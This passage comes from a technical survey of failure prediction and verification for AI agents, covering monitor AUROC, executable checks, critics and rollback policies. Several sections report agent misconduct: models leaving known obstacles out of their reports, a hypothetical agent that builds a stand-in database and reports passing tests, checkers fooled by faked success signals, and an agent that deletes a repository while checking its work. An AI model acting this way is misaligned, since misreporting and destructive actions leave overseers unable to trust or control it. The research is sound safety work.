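Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also re-tested published systems, including the activity-map classifier of Cho and colleagues. Their rebuilt version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

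On the SWE-rebench runs, the released features of EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues' benchmark-shortening system, gave a pooled AUROC as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but a within-task AUROC of 0.50. The within-task figure stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. At the end of the run it was still below 0.58, compared with 0.77 pooled.

Part of the apparent early signal comes from the choice of checkpoints. Cho and colleagues measured early prediction at fractions of the finished run, such as 25%. As in the study of web-research agents, these checkpoints reveal the run's final length, which isn't available to a live monitor. The rebuilt classifier had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. Using the final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

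Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether hidden activations predict failure, using ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained linear probes on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The probes could identify the repository almost perfectly, so weak probes alone don't explain these results. For Laguna, the experiment would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but it could have missed one of 0.53.

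Ruan and colleagues found that probes could predict failure from the first round of TextCraft, but they computed AUROC over runs pooled from 100 tasks, with eight runs per task. The probes may therefore have mostly measured how hard each recipe was. Their recordings would allow a within-task test, but no one has done one yet. The re-test doesn't settle this, because fixing software is a very different task from TextCraft and Ruan and colleagues' agents were much smaller.

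### Deeper runs and stronger models

Later turns do reveal some information about the run. Among SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures come from the same runs, so short runs dropping out can't explain the rise. The rise is consistent with predictors being able to detect a mistake only after it has visible consequences.

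The signal was weaker for stronger models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and its within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.83, and the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. Among the Llama models running SWE-agent, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for the 8B model and 0.57 for the 405B model. For the 480B SWE-rebench agent, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 through 20 turns.

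If this pattern continues, the failures of frontier agents in late 2026 will be harder to predict early than most published results suggest, because researchers have mostly tested monitors on weaker models. But the pattern is only an association, and the models differ in more than capability. Each model is also scored only on the tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ between strong and weak models. The individual scores are noisy too. LiveClawBench provides an average of about 59 same-task pairs per model, so a predictor that guessed at random would often score at least 0.07 above or below 0.50.

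*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Seven models each attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues once. A difficulty score based on 16 other models' results had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the first 20 steps of a run reached about 0.62.

Shi and Assunção had only one run per model, so they compared different models on the same issue. Their predictors ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed, but only about 42% of the time, worse than chance, when the generally stronger model had failed. The predictors did not receive the model's identity as input, but they had evidently learned to identify weaker models from the text. Adding the predictors' scores to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably change the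 AUROC.

The early signal is weak even though runs of the same task do differ in outcome. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models and attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Some of that 42% probably comes from slips that happen after the predictor makes its forecast.

### How accurate a monitor would have to be

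A weak signal could still be worth using if stopping a run did little harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy picked a task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random. It received the run's result, and the run's tokens were subtracted from the budget. The goal was to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget ran out.

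The best practical policies prioritized tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, taking their initial estimates from another model's results on the same tasks. With 2 million tokens, one such policy solved 162 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in rotation and 173 for a policy given the true success rates. These results overstate what a new user could achieve, because the policies were given each task's average token use in advance.

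The researchers then added a monitor that used the rebuilt classifier and could stop a run after five turns. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, the average number solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, though none of these differences was statistically clear. Early stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks by difficulty alone.

They also simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC to find the lowest value at which stopping runs helped. This threshold was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. It rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor made more of its errors on hard tasks. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

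The requirement is probably so high because a policy that picks promising tasks leaves few failures to catch. Suppose 90 of 100 runs on those tasks would succeed, and a monitor catches half the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the successes. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, well above what the tested monitors achieved early on. Yet the monitor would stop nine runs that would have succeeded and only five that would have failed.

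Random slips may also prevent a predictor from reaching the required accuracy early in a run. In the earlier 30-step example, even a perfect detector of past slips had an AUROC of only 0.77 at the halfway point.

The thresholds come from recorded runs on coding tasks, so they may change in live use. They also apply only when the goal is to solve as many tasks as possible per token. A company worried about an agent deleting customer records might accept many more false alarms.

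In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined another response to an alarm, restarting the same task. They replayed 147,002 coding runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens shared between the first attempt and any restart. One policy restarted the half of runs with the lowest predicted success at 20,000 tokens, and another restarted the same number at random. The predictor's choices beat the random ones by 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points in two of the four combinations of model and agent software, and did worse by 0.5 and 0.7 points in the other two.

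Srinivasan and colleagues split the predictor's two-point gain into a part from choosing between tasks, about 1.75 points, and a part from choosing between runs of the same task, only 0.24 points. Little of the gain therefore came from recognising failing runs. The predictor mostly restarted runs of hard tasks, where there was less success to lose. Letting every run continue was better than both the predictor's restarts and the policy they were compared with. In the setting with the two-point gain, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% for the predictor's restarts.

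### The same problem in reasoning chains

Probes on mathematical reasoning have the same weakness. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used public data in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496.

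The pooled figure also fell to 0.586 by the 16th token. The hidden state right after the prompt apparently contains a lot of information about the question, and that information fades as the model writes.

In a much larger set of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each solution by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution or the question. For 92% of the problems, the score came from only one other attempt, so a single result was enough to reach the AUROC range that papers report for probes.

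Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem worked well on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. The model rarely failed these three problems. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with little or no reasoning. A monitor could catch that kind of failure early, but these problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

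### Training on runs of the same task

Most of these predictors were trained on a mixture of tasks, so they may have learned to recognise task difficulty because that was easiest to learn. Training on pairs of a successful and a failed run of the same task prevents this, because the task's difficulty is the same in both runs.

Training probes on right and wrong attempts at the same question works well on finished reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) collected 32 attempts per question from four small models on three benchmarks. Ordinary probes, applied 15% of the way through an attempt, had average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions but only 0.51 to 0.55 within them. Probes trained on same-question attempts and applied to the last phase of the reasoning reached 0.61 to 0.94 within questions. When the researchers used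 these probes to choose one of 32 attempts, Gemma3-4B got 75.3% of the harder mathematics problems right, compared with 68.7% for the best of the other probes.

By the last phase, the model has nearly finished its work. He et al. also define phases by the length of the finished attempt, so their method suits choosing between completed attempts but not monitoring one in progress.

Training on same-task pairs has done little to improve predictions early in coding runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor this way on the SWE-agent runs, and its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model the same way and tested it 20,000 tokens into the runs. By then, 88% of the agents had run a test and 33% had edited code, but the within-task AUROC was still 0.50. Outcomes were no easier to predict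 on tasks the agent usually solved than on those it usually failed.

A simpler predictor based on counts of the agent's actions improved slightly as the runs went on, reaching 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. These results are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because both groups used the same 67,074 SWE-rebench runs and share a researcher.

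Wang and colleagues present the strongest case for a live monitor of coding agents. Their monitor learned partly from same-task pairs and raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. With thresholds set to stop about 15% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. It caught 44.9% without the recent steps in its input, and a rule based on step count alone caught 40.7%. The recent steps therefore improve detection, but they could do so by indicating either that the run has gone wrong or that the task is hard. A within-task AUROC would distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues' main results don't include one.

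When Srinivasan and colleagues adapted this monitor, they left out its training on the share of failing tests that the current code would pass, so their result at 20,000 tokens doesn't show that the full version would fail.

Even finished coding runs are hard to rank within a task. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the correct fix overlapped with the code the agent had changed. This measure requires knowing the correct fix, yet its within-task AUROC was only 0.62. However, Scout, a selector built by Rahman and colleagues, raised success rates by choosing between finished attempts at the same task, so it must have ranked them with some success.

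### When knowing the difficulty is enough

A predictor that recognises only hard tasks is good enough for some purposes. EarlyEval only has to estimate how many of a benchmark's tasks an agent solves, so a forecast based on difficulty can save steps without changing the total much. But such a forecast could miss a new agent's improvement on tasks that earlier agents failed. Difficulty estimates can also help a company decide which tasks to give an agent and which to give a stronger model or a person from the start.

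Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, use 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks to predict a task's difficulty before any run. They point out that a high estimate can also mean that a task is broken, with an environment that makes success impossible. But they found that the AUROC for predicting outcomes can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are poor. A developer who plans to allocate work by difficulty should therefore compare the estimates with actual success rates on each task.

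## Environment feedback and executable checks

A failure predictor that can query the environment has an advantage over one that only reads the run. In the example of 100 shop runs with identical contexts, one database query separates the 30 runs that have the currency column from the 70 that don't. If the agent never sees the query result and, as before, succeeds in 90% of runs with the column and 10% of runs without it, flagging every run without the column predicts failure with an AUROC of about 0.87.

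Let $B$ stand for whether the column exists, $c$ for the context, $z$ for the query's result and $r$ for anything the model writes after rereading its context. Then

$$I(B; r \mid c) = 0, \qquad I(B; z \mid c) = H(B \mid c) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

The first quantity is zero because $r$ depends only on the context and on random sampling. Rereading can't supply a fact that the context doesn't determine, but it can still help when the model has ignored evidence in the context, as the Claude models did when they mistook real systems for a simulation.

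### Five kinds of check

An executable check is a program that tests the state of the environment or the finished work. The table lists error messages and four kinds of check, roughly in order of how much a pass confirms.

| Check | What a pass confirms | When the missing column comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | The tool noticed no failure | After step 34, when the new code first runs on the real database |
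| Read-back | One particular change is in place | Step 5 |
| Preconditions and postconditions | A call changed what it should and nothing else | End of step 4 |
| Unit tests | The code gives the right results on chosen inputs | The first test run on the real database |
| Independent end-state checker | The finished environment meets the task's requirements | After the agent declares the task done |

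Error messages cover only the failures that a tool's programmers anticipated and reported. The migration script's error handler suppressed the one message that mattered.

A read-back queries the environment to check a change the agent has just made. At step 5, the shop agent would list the columns of the orders table, find no currency column, and run the migration again at step 6. The query should use a new connection, because in some databases the connection that made a change can see it before it is committed. The query also has to reach the real database, because the same query sent to the agent's stand-in would find the column.

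*VeriCUA* (2026) uses read-only checks on Android devices. Its instructions call for checking each requirement twice, using different methods where possible. They also recommend broad reads, such as listing a folder, over testing for one filename, because the agent may have saved the file in another valid place. For the same reason, the shop's read-back should list all the columns instead of checking only for one called "currency".

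Preconditions state what must be true before a tool call, and postconditions state what must be true after it. For the migration, the precondition is that the orders table exists and has no currency column. Afterwards the column should exist, and every order should still be there with its other fields unchanged. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits agents' tools this way, comparing the state of a fresh environment before and after each tool is called. The audit also scans the tools' code for functions that write data and return a hard-coded success message, and flags them for human review. *HERA* (2026) includes a related check for partial updates left by failed calls. Developers can have the software run such checks on every call, so the checks don't depend on the agent detecting a problem first.

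Unit tests cover more behaviour, but a pass applies only to the system they ran on. Benchmarks use end-state checkers for scoring because the results do not depend on the steps the agent took or its account of the work, but these checkers run last.

### Self-correction

Asking a model to review its own work is easier than building a check, but Jie Huang and colleagues argued against relying on it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the evidence in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues summarise this early work as showing that the reported gains depended on the quality of the feedback and the cost of extra attempts.

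Both papers predate reasoning models, but newer models can still be poor judges without outside evidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, model reviewers that could read a finished patch but not run it did little better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways to check the work of coding agents that could run commands, using seven models on parts of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some designs the agent checked its own work, prompted by instructions at the start, reminders during the work or a request when it tried to finish. In others, a separate, low-cost model acted as critic and could access the agent's workspace but not change the work. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points.

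| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, instructed at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Agent, reminded during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent, sent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic raised the total cost by only 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench, while rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish raised it by 48% to 76%. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since Zhang and colleagues chose the SWE-bench tasks partly for their room for improvement. This should affect all the designs alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

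In one task, a MiniMax-M2.5 agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared it finished. The agent and the critic could both run tests, but only the critic tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed that line, and the agent then fixed the pattern.

The results only partly support the idea that the critic helps because its fresh context is free of the agent's false beliefs. Critics that also read the full record of the run did about 2.5 points better on Terminal-Bench than critics that saw only the changes. On SWE-bench, reading the record helped in one comparison and hurt in the other. The critic was also a different model from the agent in every case, which could explain some of the gain.

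### Agent-written checks as predictors of failure

Most real tasks come without a checker, so an agent would have to write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, using only the information available to an agent doing the task. The checkers were then run on 4,993 hidden test cases, each a correct or incorrect solution. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of incorrect ones. Across all the models, checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of incorrect ones.

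These rates can be roughly compared with confidence scores by converting them to AUROC. The AUROC of a pass-or-fail check is the average of its two success rates, because ties count half. Yin and colleagues compute the rates within each task before averaging, so the result is a within-task AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 for the weakest model. Predictors that read up to the first 20 turns of coding runs had within-task AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.65.

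The comparison favours the checkers because they judged finished solutions and researchers had constructed the wrong ones, some of which left the task barely started. Results on software fixes also varied by model, with the same calculation giving AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.88.

A pass from one of these checkers is more informative than a fail. If half of all solutions are correct, at least 93% of those that GPT-6 Astra's checkers pass are correct, but up to a quarter of those they fail may be correct too. Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's checkers, about a third rejected every solution.

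In one such checker, written for a banking task, the agent's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent's own trial solution also omitted the lookup. That trial failed for another reason, after the agent had used up its budget for running code, and the agent submitted the checker anyway.

Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checkers in detail. For eight of them, the agent never got a correct solution to pass the checker. For the other eight, it had tested only solutions that the faulty rule happened to allow, so more tests of the same kind would also have passed. Yin and colleagues picked these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

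The shop agent's tests have the opposite fault, since they pass incorrect work. The agent wrongly assumed that the column exists, so it used the column in its code and included it in the stand-in database. *VerifierBench* can't measure how often this happens. Its wrong solutions come from researchers rather than the agent that wrote the checker, so they aren't based on that agent's assumptions.

### Checking the checker

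Developers usually start by testing that a checker passes a known good solution and fails an agent that does nothing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) used both tests while generating new agent tasks, each with its own checker. It also inspected the checker's source code and had a separate agent with read-only access compare the task's instructions with its implementation.

Of 1,451 candidate tasks, 349 failed the two trials. The reviewing agent then rejected 638 (58%) of the remaining 1,102. It reported a shortcut that would earn a pass without the intended work in 565 candidates, a checker that didn't test the requested result in 323, and a requirement missing from the instructions in 255. The trials couldn't reveal the shortcuts, because they run only a good solution and an agent that does nothing, neither of which takes them. The reviewer is a language model, so some of these reports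 may be false alarms. Tests written by people may have fewer faults.

Executable checks have plenty of faults. Huang and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench+* (2024), which attributed 31% of the passing patches it examined to weak tests. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their first 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. This error helps an agent only if some of its tests are skipped, so it doesn't invalidate every published score on those tasks.

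Two further trials take little effort. The first is to run the checker twice on the same solution from the same starting state, which should give the same verdict both times. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) also requires this. The second is mutation testing, which makes a deliberate change to see whether the tests detect it. Yin and colleagues removed or altered one condition at a time in the benchmarks' checkers and confirmed that each change altered the verdict on at least one test case.

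Developers can apply the same idea to an agent's work. They could delete the currency column from a copy of the shop's database and run the agent's test suite. If the suite still passes, it doesn't test the real database. In the failed migration, the column is already missing and the suite passes, so this trial would expose the problem at once.

An agent may also try to pass a check without doing the work. Yin and colleagues included 798 attacks among their wrong solutions, such as faked success signals and attempts to interfere with the checker. The models' checkers passed between 0.8% and 13.6% of these attacks. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a checker is good, because a checker that rejects everything also rejects every attack. The rates also don't measure how often agents actually cheat. *Signed RL Environments* tries to remove the opportunity to cheat by searching every software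 image the agent can reach for the expected answers, and by refusing to run if the code under test can read the hidden cases.

### Missing checks and late ones

For some work, no program can decide whether the result is good. Zhang and colleagues included 18 such tasks, among them a playable game and an interactive sales chart, and asked people to compare the results with those of an unassisted agent. The separate critic helped here too, with a net preference (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of between 13 and 24 points, compared with −3 to +3 for designs in which the agent checked itself. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised its net preference further. A program may still be able to check part of such a task, such as whether a chart loads and its filters respond, so that only the chart's appearance is left to judgement.

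A check may also come too late. If an agent emails the wrong customer, checking the sent folder only confirms the mistake. For actions like this, the agent has to check a precondition before acting, such as whether the address matches the order, or rehearse the action on a copy of the system. Even a precondition check can go out of date if the environment changes before the agent acts.

Checks can cause failures when they change the environment. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to set up a website that updates whenever someone adds code to a repository. When instructed to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the script that triggers the updates, so the run failed. The model passed without the instruction. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the task after being asked to recheck its work, because it left test content on the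 site. Read-only checks like those in *VeriCUA* avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the site updates when someone adds code.

### Feedback that nobody uses

Agents often don't check their edits. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. Reminders sent as user messages led agents to run commands within two turns in 90% to 97% of cases, but they didn't always test the right thing. For example, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster database query gave the same output as the original but overlooked the limit on the query's running time.

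Detecting a fault also doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it in time. GLM-5.2's critic correctly reported that a program failed to clean up after cancelled tasks, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had repaired the program.

An agent can also run into an obstacle and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one such evaluation "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card's summary describes the obstacles as known, so the models had received the environment's feedback and then left it out of their reports.

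A supervisor who relies on an agent's final report can miss a problem that a check found. Suppose the shop agent runs the read-back, finds that the column is missing, builds its stand-in database to get around the problem, and reports that all tests pass. The check found the missing column, but the owner never hears about it. The software around the agent can prevent this by sending check results directly to the supervisor.

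### Using confidence alongside checks

Combining a check with a confidence score predicts success better than either alone only if the two tend to fail on different runs. Suppose half of all runs are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A run that passes is then right with probability 0.82. Suppose the agent is also highly confident in 80% of right runs and 40% of wrong ones. If the two signals' errors are unrelated, a run that passes the check with high confidence is right with probability 0.90. But if the agent is just as confident in the wrong runs that pass as in the right ones, because the same false belief led to both the pass and the confidence, the probability stays at 0.82.

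An agent's confidence therefore adds little information to tests that the agent wrote from the same beliefs, but may add more to a check that somebody else designed. Confidence is also a poor guide to when a read-back is needed, because it stays high after a silent failure. A rule that requires a read-back after every database change doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

Confidence is more useful when the agent is uncertain about what it should do. If the shop's owner has never said whether refunds should use the customer's original currency, the agent can't find out by querying the shop's database. But if it splits its probability between two versions of the refund page, the split at least shows that the instructions allow both.

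## Deciding when to stop, restart or ask for help

Failure predictors and checks estimate how likely a run is to fail. Whether to interrupt the run also depends on how bad a failure would be, how disruptive the interruption would be, and whether interrupting would help.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a run will succeed with probability $q$ if the agent carries on. A failure costs $L$, and handing the run to a person, who always puts things right, costs $C$. Handing over is cheaper on average when

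$$(1-q)\,L > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If the shop's owner needs 10 minutes to look at a run and 40 minutes to clean up after a failed one, the agent should hand over when the risk of failure is above 25%. If the owner is so busy that those 10 minutes are worth 20 ordinary ones, the threshold rises to 50%. If the next action would delete order records that take 1,000 minutes to reconstruct, the threshold falls from 25% to 1%. So the same agent might edit code without asking but have to stop before deleting a table.

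Time already spent doesn't enter the rule, because it is gone either way. Past work matters when the alternative is to restart, since a new run has to repeat it. Suppose each step costs $c$, a success is worth $V$, and a fresh run would take as many steps in total and succeed with probability $q_0$. Restarting at step $t$ is then worthwhile only if

$$q < q_0 - \frac{t\,c}{V}$$

With $q_0 = 0.6$ and a success worth 100 steps, the agent should restart at step 5 if its chance of success is below 0.55, but at step 25 only if it is below 0.35.

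*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared restarting after a tool failure with rolling back and repeating only the interrupted turn. When the failure came late, rolling back used 20.2% less energy per success than restarting. When it came early, the difference was 2.9%, well within the margin of error.

A supervisor can also wait one more step before deciding. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats handing over to a stronger model as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent keeps updating an estimate of its eventual success. Waiting makes sense if the next step is a harmless test that will settle the question, but not if it is an irreversible payment.

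*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the threshold $1 - C/L$ minimises the expected cost of a single decision if the probabilities are calibrated. It also tests whether eight models follow this threshold. The models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then chose between acting on the prediction and passing it to a person. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91%.

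If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the better choice 64.7% of the time by default, and 87.1% when it was given this ratio and allowed to reason for longer. Fine-tuning raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%. But when the prompt didn't state the accuracy, that model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. An agent in the middle of a run doesn't have this figure unless a failure predictor supplies it.

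### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 20% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the successes. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 180 that will fail and 80 that will succeed, so about 69% of its alarms are right. Of the 740 runs it doesn't flag, 20 fail, or 2.7%.

This monitor is useful only if the threshold for handing over lies between 2.7%, the risk for unflagged runs, and 69%, the risk for flagged ones. At a threshold of 25%, the shop's owner should look at only the flagged runs, but at 1% the owner has to look at every run.

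The same monitor becomes less useful as the agent improves. If 5% of runs fail, 32% of its alarms are right, and if 2% fail, about 16% are. At a 2% failure rate, the owner with a 25% threshold should ignore its alarms. Real monitors can also be much weaker than this one. At the earlier 20% failure rate, only about half of the alarms from the looser setting of Wang and colleagues' monitor for coding agents would be right.

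### Interventions that do harm

The expected-loss rule assumes that interrupting a run fixes it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small critic model that predicted failure during runs with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the risk above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without recalibrating the critic. The table gives success rates without the critic, then the range across the four versions with it.

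| Agent | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by $pr - (1-p)d$, so intervention helps only if

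$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. When an intervention undid a correct answer, the agent often switched to unnecessary searches, which set off more alarms.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. The critic's AUROC may also overstate how useful it was, because the figure pools steps from only 21 test tasks and could largely reflect which tasks were hard. In one comparison on HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps.

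Better prediction would still have had limited benefits. Intervening only in runs that were certain to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a monitor, to measure the agent's failure rate ($p$), the share of failing runs that intervention rescues ($r$) and the share of successful runs it ruins ($d$). Their pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld gave $r \approx 12\%$ and $d \approx 56\%$, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best version gained 2.8 points. The estimate of $d$ is rough because the pilot had few successful runs to measure it on.

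Reflection triggered by low stated confidence looks much safer on the same measure. Zhang and colleagues, whose method raised ALFWorld success by 10.7 points, report that it corrected 14.3% of cases and made 3.6% worse. They describe these as shares of the original failures and successes, but the difference between them equals the 10.7-point gain only if both are shares of all tasks. On that reading, $r$ is about 39% and $d$ about 6%, and reflection helps whenever more than about 13% of runs fail.

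One likely reason is that the agent reflects before its action reaches the environment, and its new proposals may include the original one. Extra sampling also accounts for part of the gain, since sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote added 5.9 points by itself. The agents in the two studies were very different, so we can't tell from the comparison how much safer reflection is in itself.

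### Matching the response to the signal

| Response | Signal that suits it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | Low confidence in an action that hasn't run yet | More confidence in the same wrong plan |
| Gather information | Doubt about a fact that a tool can check | The query reaches the wrong system |
| Roll back | A failed check that points to a particular step | Effects outside the saved state remain |
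| Restart | Low confidence in a finished run, or failure with no identifiable cause | Good work is lost |
| Ask | A choice that only the user can settle, or a task that looks too hard | The answer comes too late to help |
| Abort | Low chance of success whatever the agent does next | A run that would have succeeded is lost |

A task can be predicted to be hard before the agent starts, so the natural response is to ask for guidance at the start, or to give the task to a person or a stronger model. Rolling back would only return the agent to the same hard task. If a check shows that a particular step went wrong, restoring a copy saved just before that step is more useful than general advice.

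Even then, another repair sometimes takes less work than rolling back. If the shop agent discovers the missing column at step 34, rerunning the migration may be enough, because the code from the 30 steps in between was written for a database that has the column.

Agents are poor at repairing their own errors in place, though. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) took 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks, restored the environment to the moment after each one, and had 12 models continue from there. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. In the customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs unaided and 27% with repair guidance. These rates include runs that started from errors nobody could have fixed. Dokme and colleagues proved this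 for 15 of the 129 errors.

In one of the three environments, telling the models that an error had occurred, or even where, hardly changed how often they corrected errors with a known fix. Guidance on how to repair the error raised corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. It helped strong models most. On 18 fixable customer-service errors, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 with guidance, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered from none.

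Finishing the task is also weak evidence that the agent fixed its earlier error. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. In some cases, that error was a duplicate payment.

A rollback has to restore the agent's context as well as its environment, or the context will describe changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both to the same point and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates information that the rollback invalidates from information that remains true. After the shop agent returns to step 3, its context should no longer include the rebuilt invoice page, but it should still include the fact that the script prints "Migration complete" even when the migration fails. Keeping the whole failed attempt in the context would be risky, given how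 much failed solutions lowered accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Software cannot roll back some of an agent's effects. If an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying can pay twice, so the agent should first look up the payment with the service. After a rollback, the agent may also write a slightly different request that the service treats as new. For actions that can't be undone, *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes compensating actions, an idea from databases. For example, a refund makes up for a duplicate charge without erasing it.

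### When to ask the user

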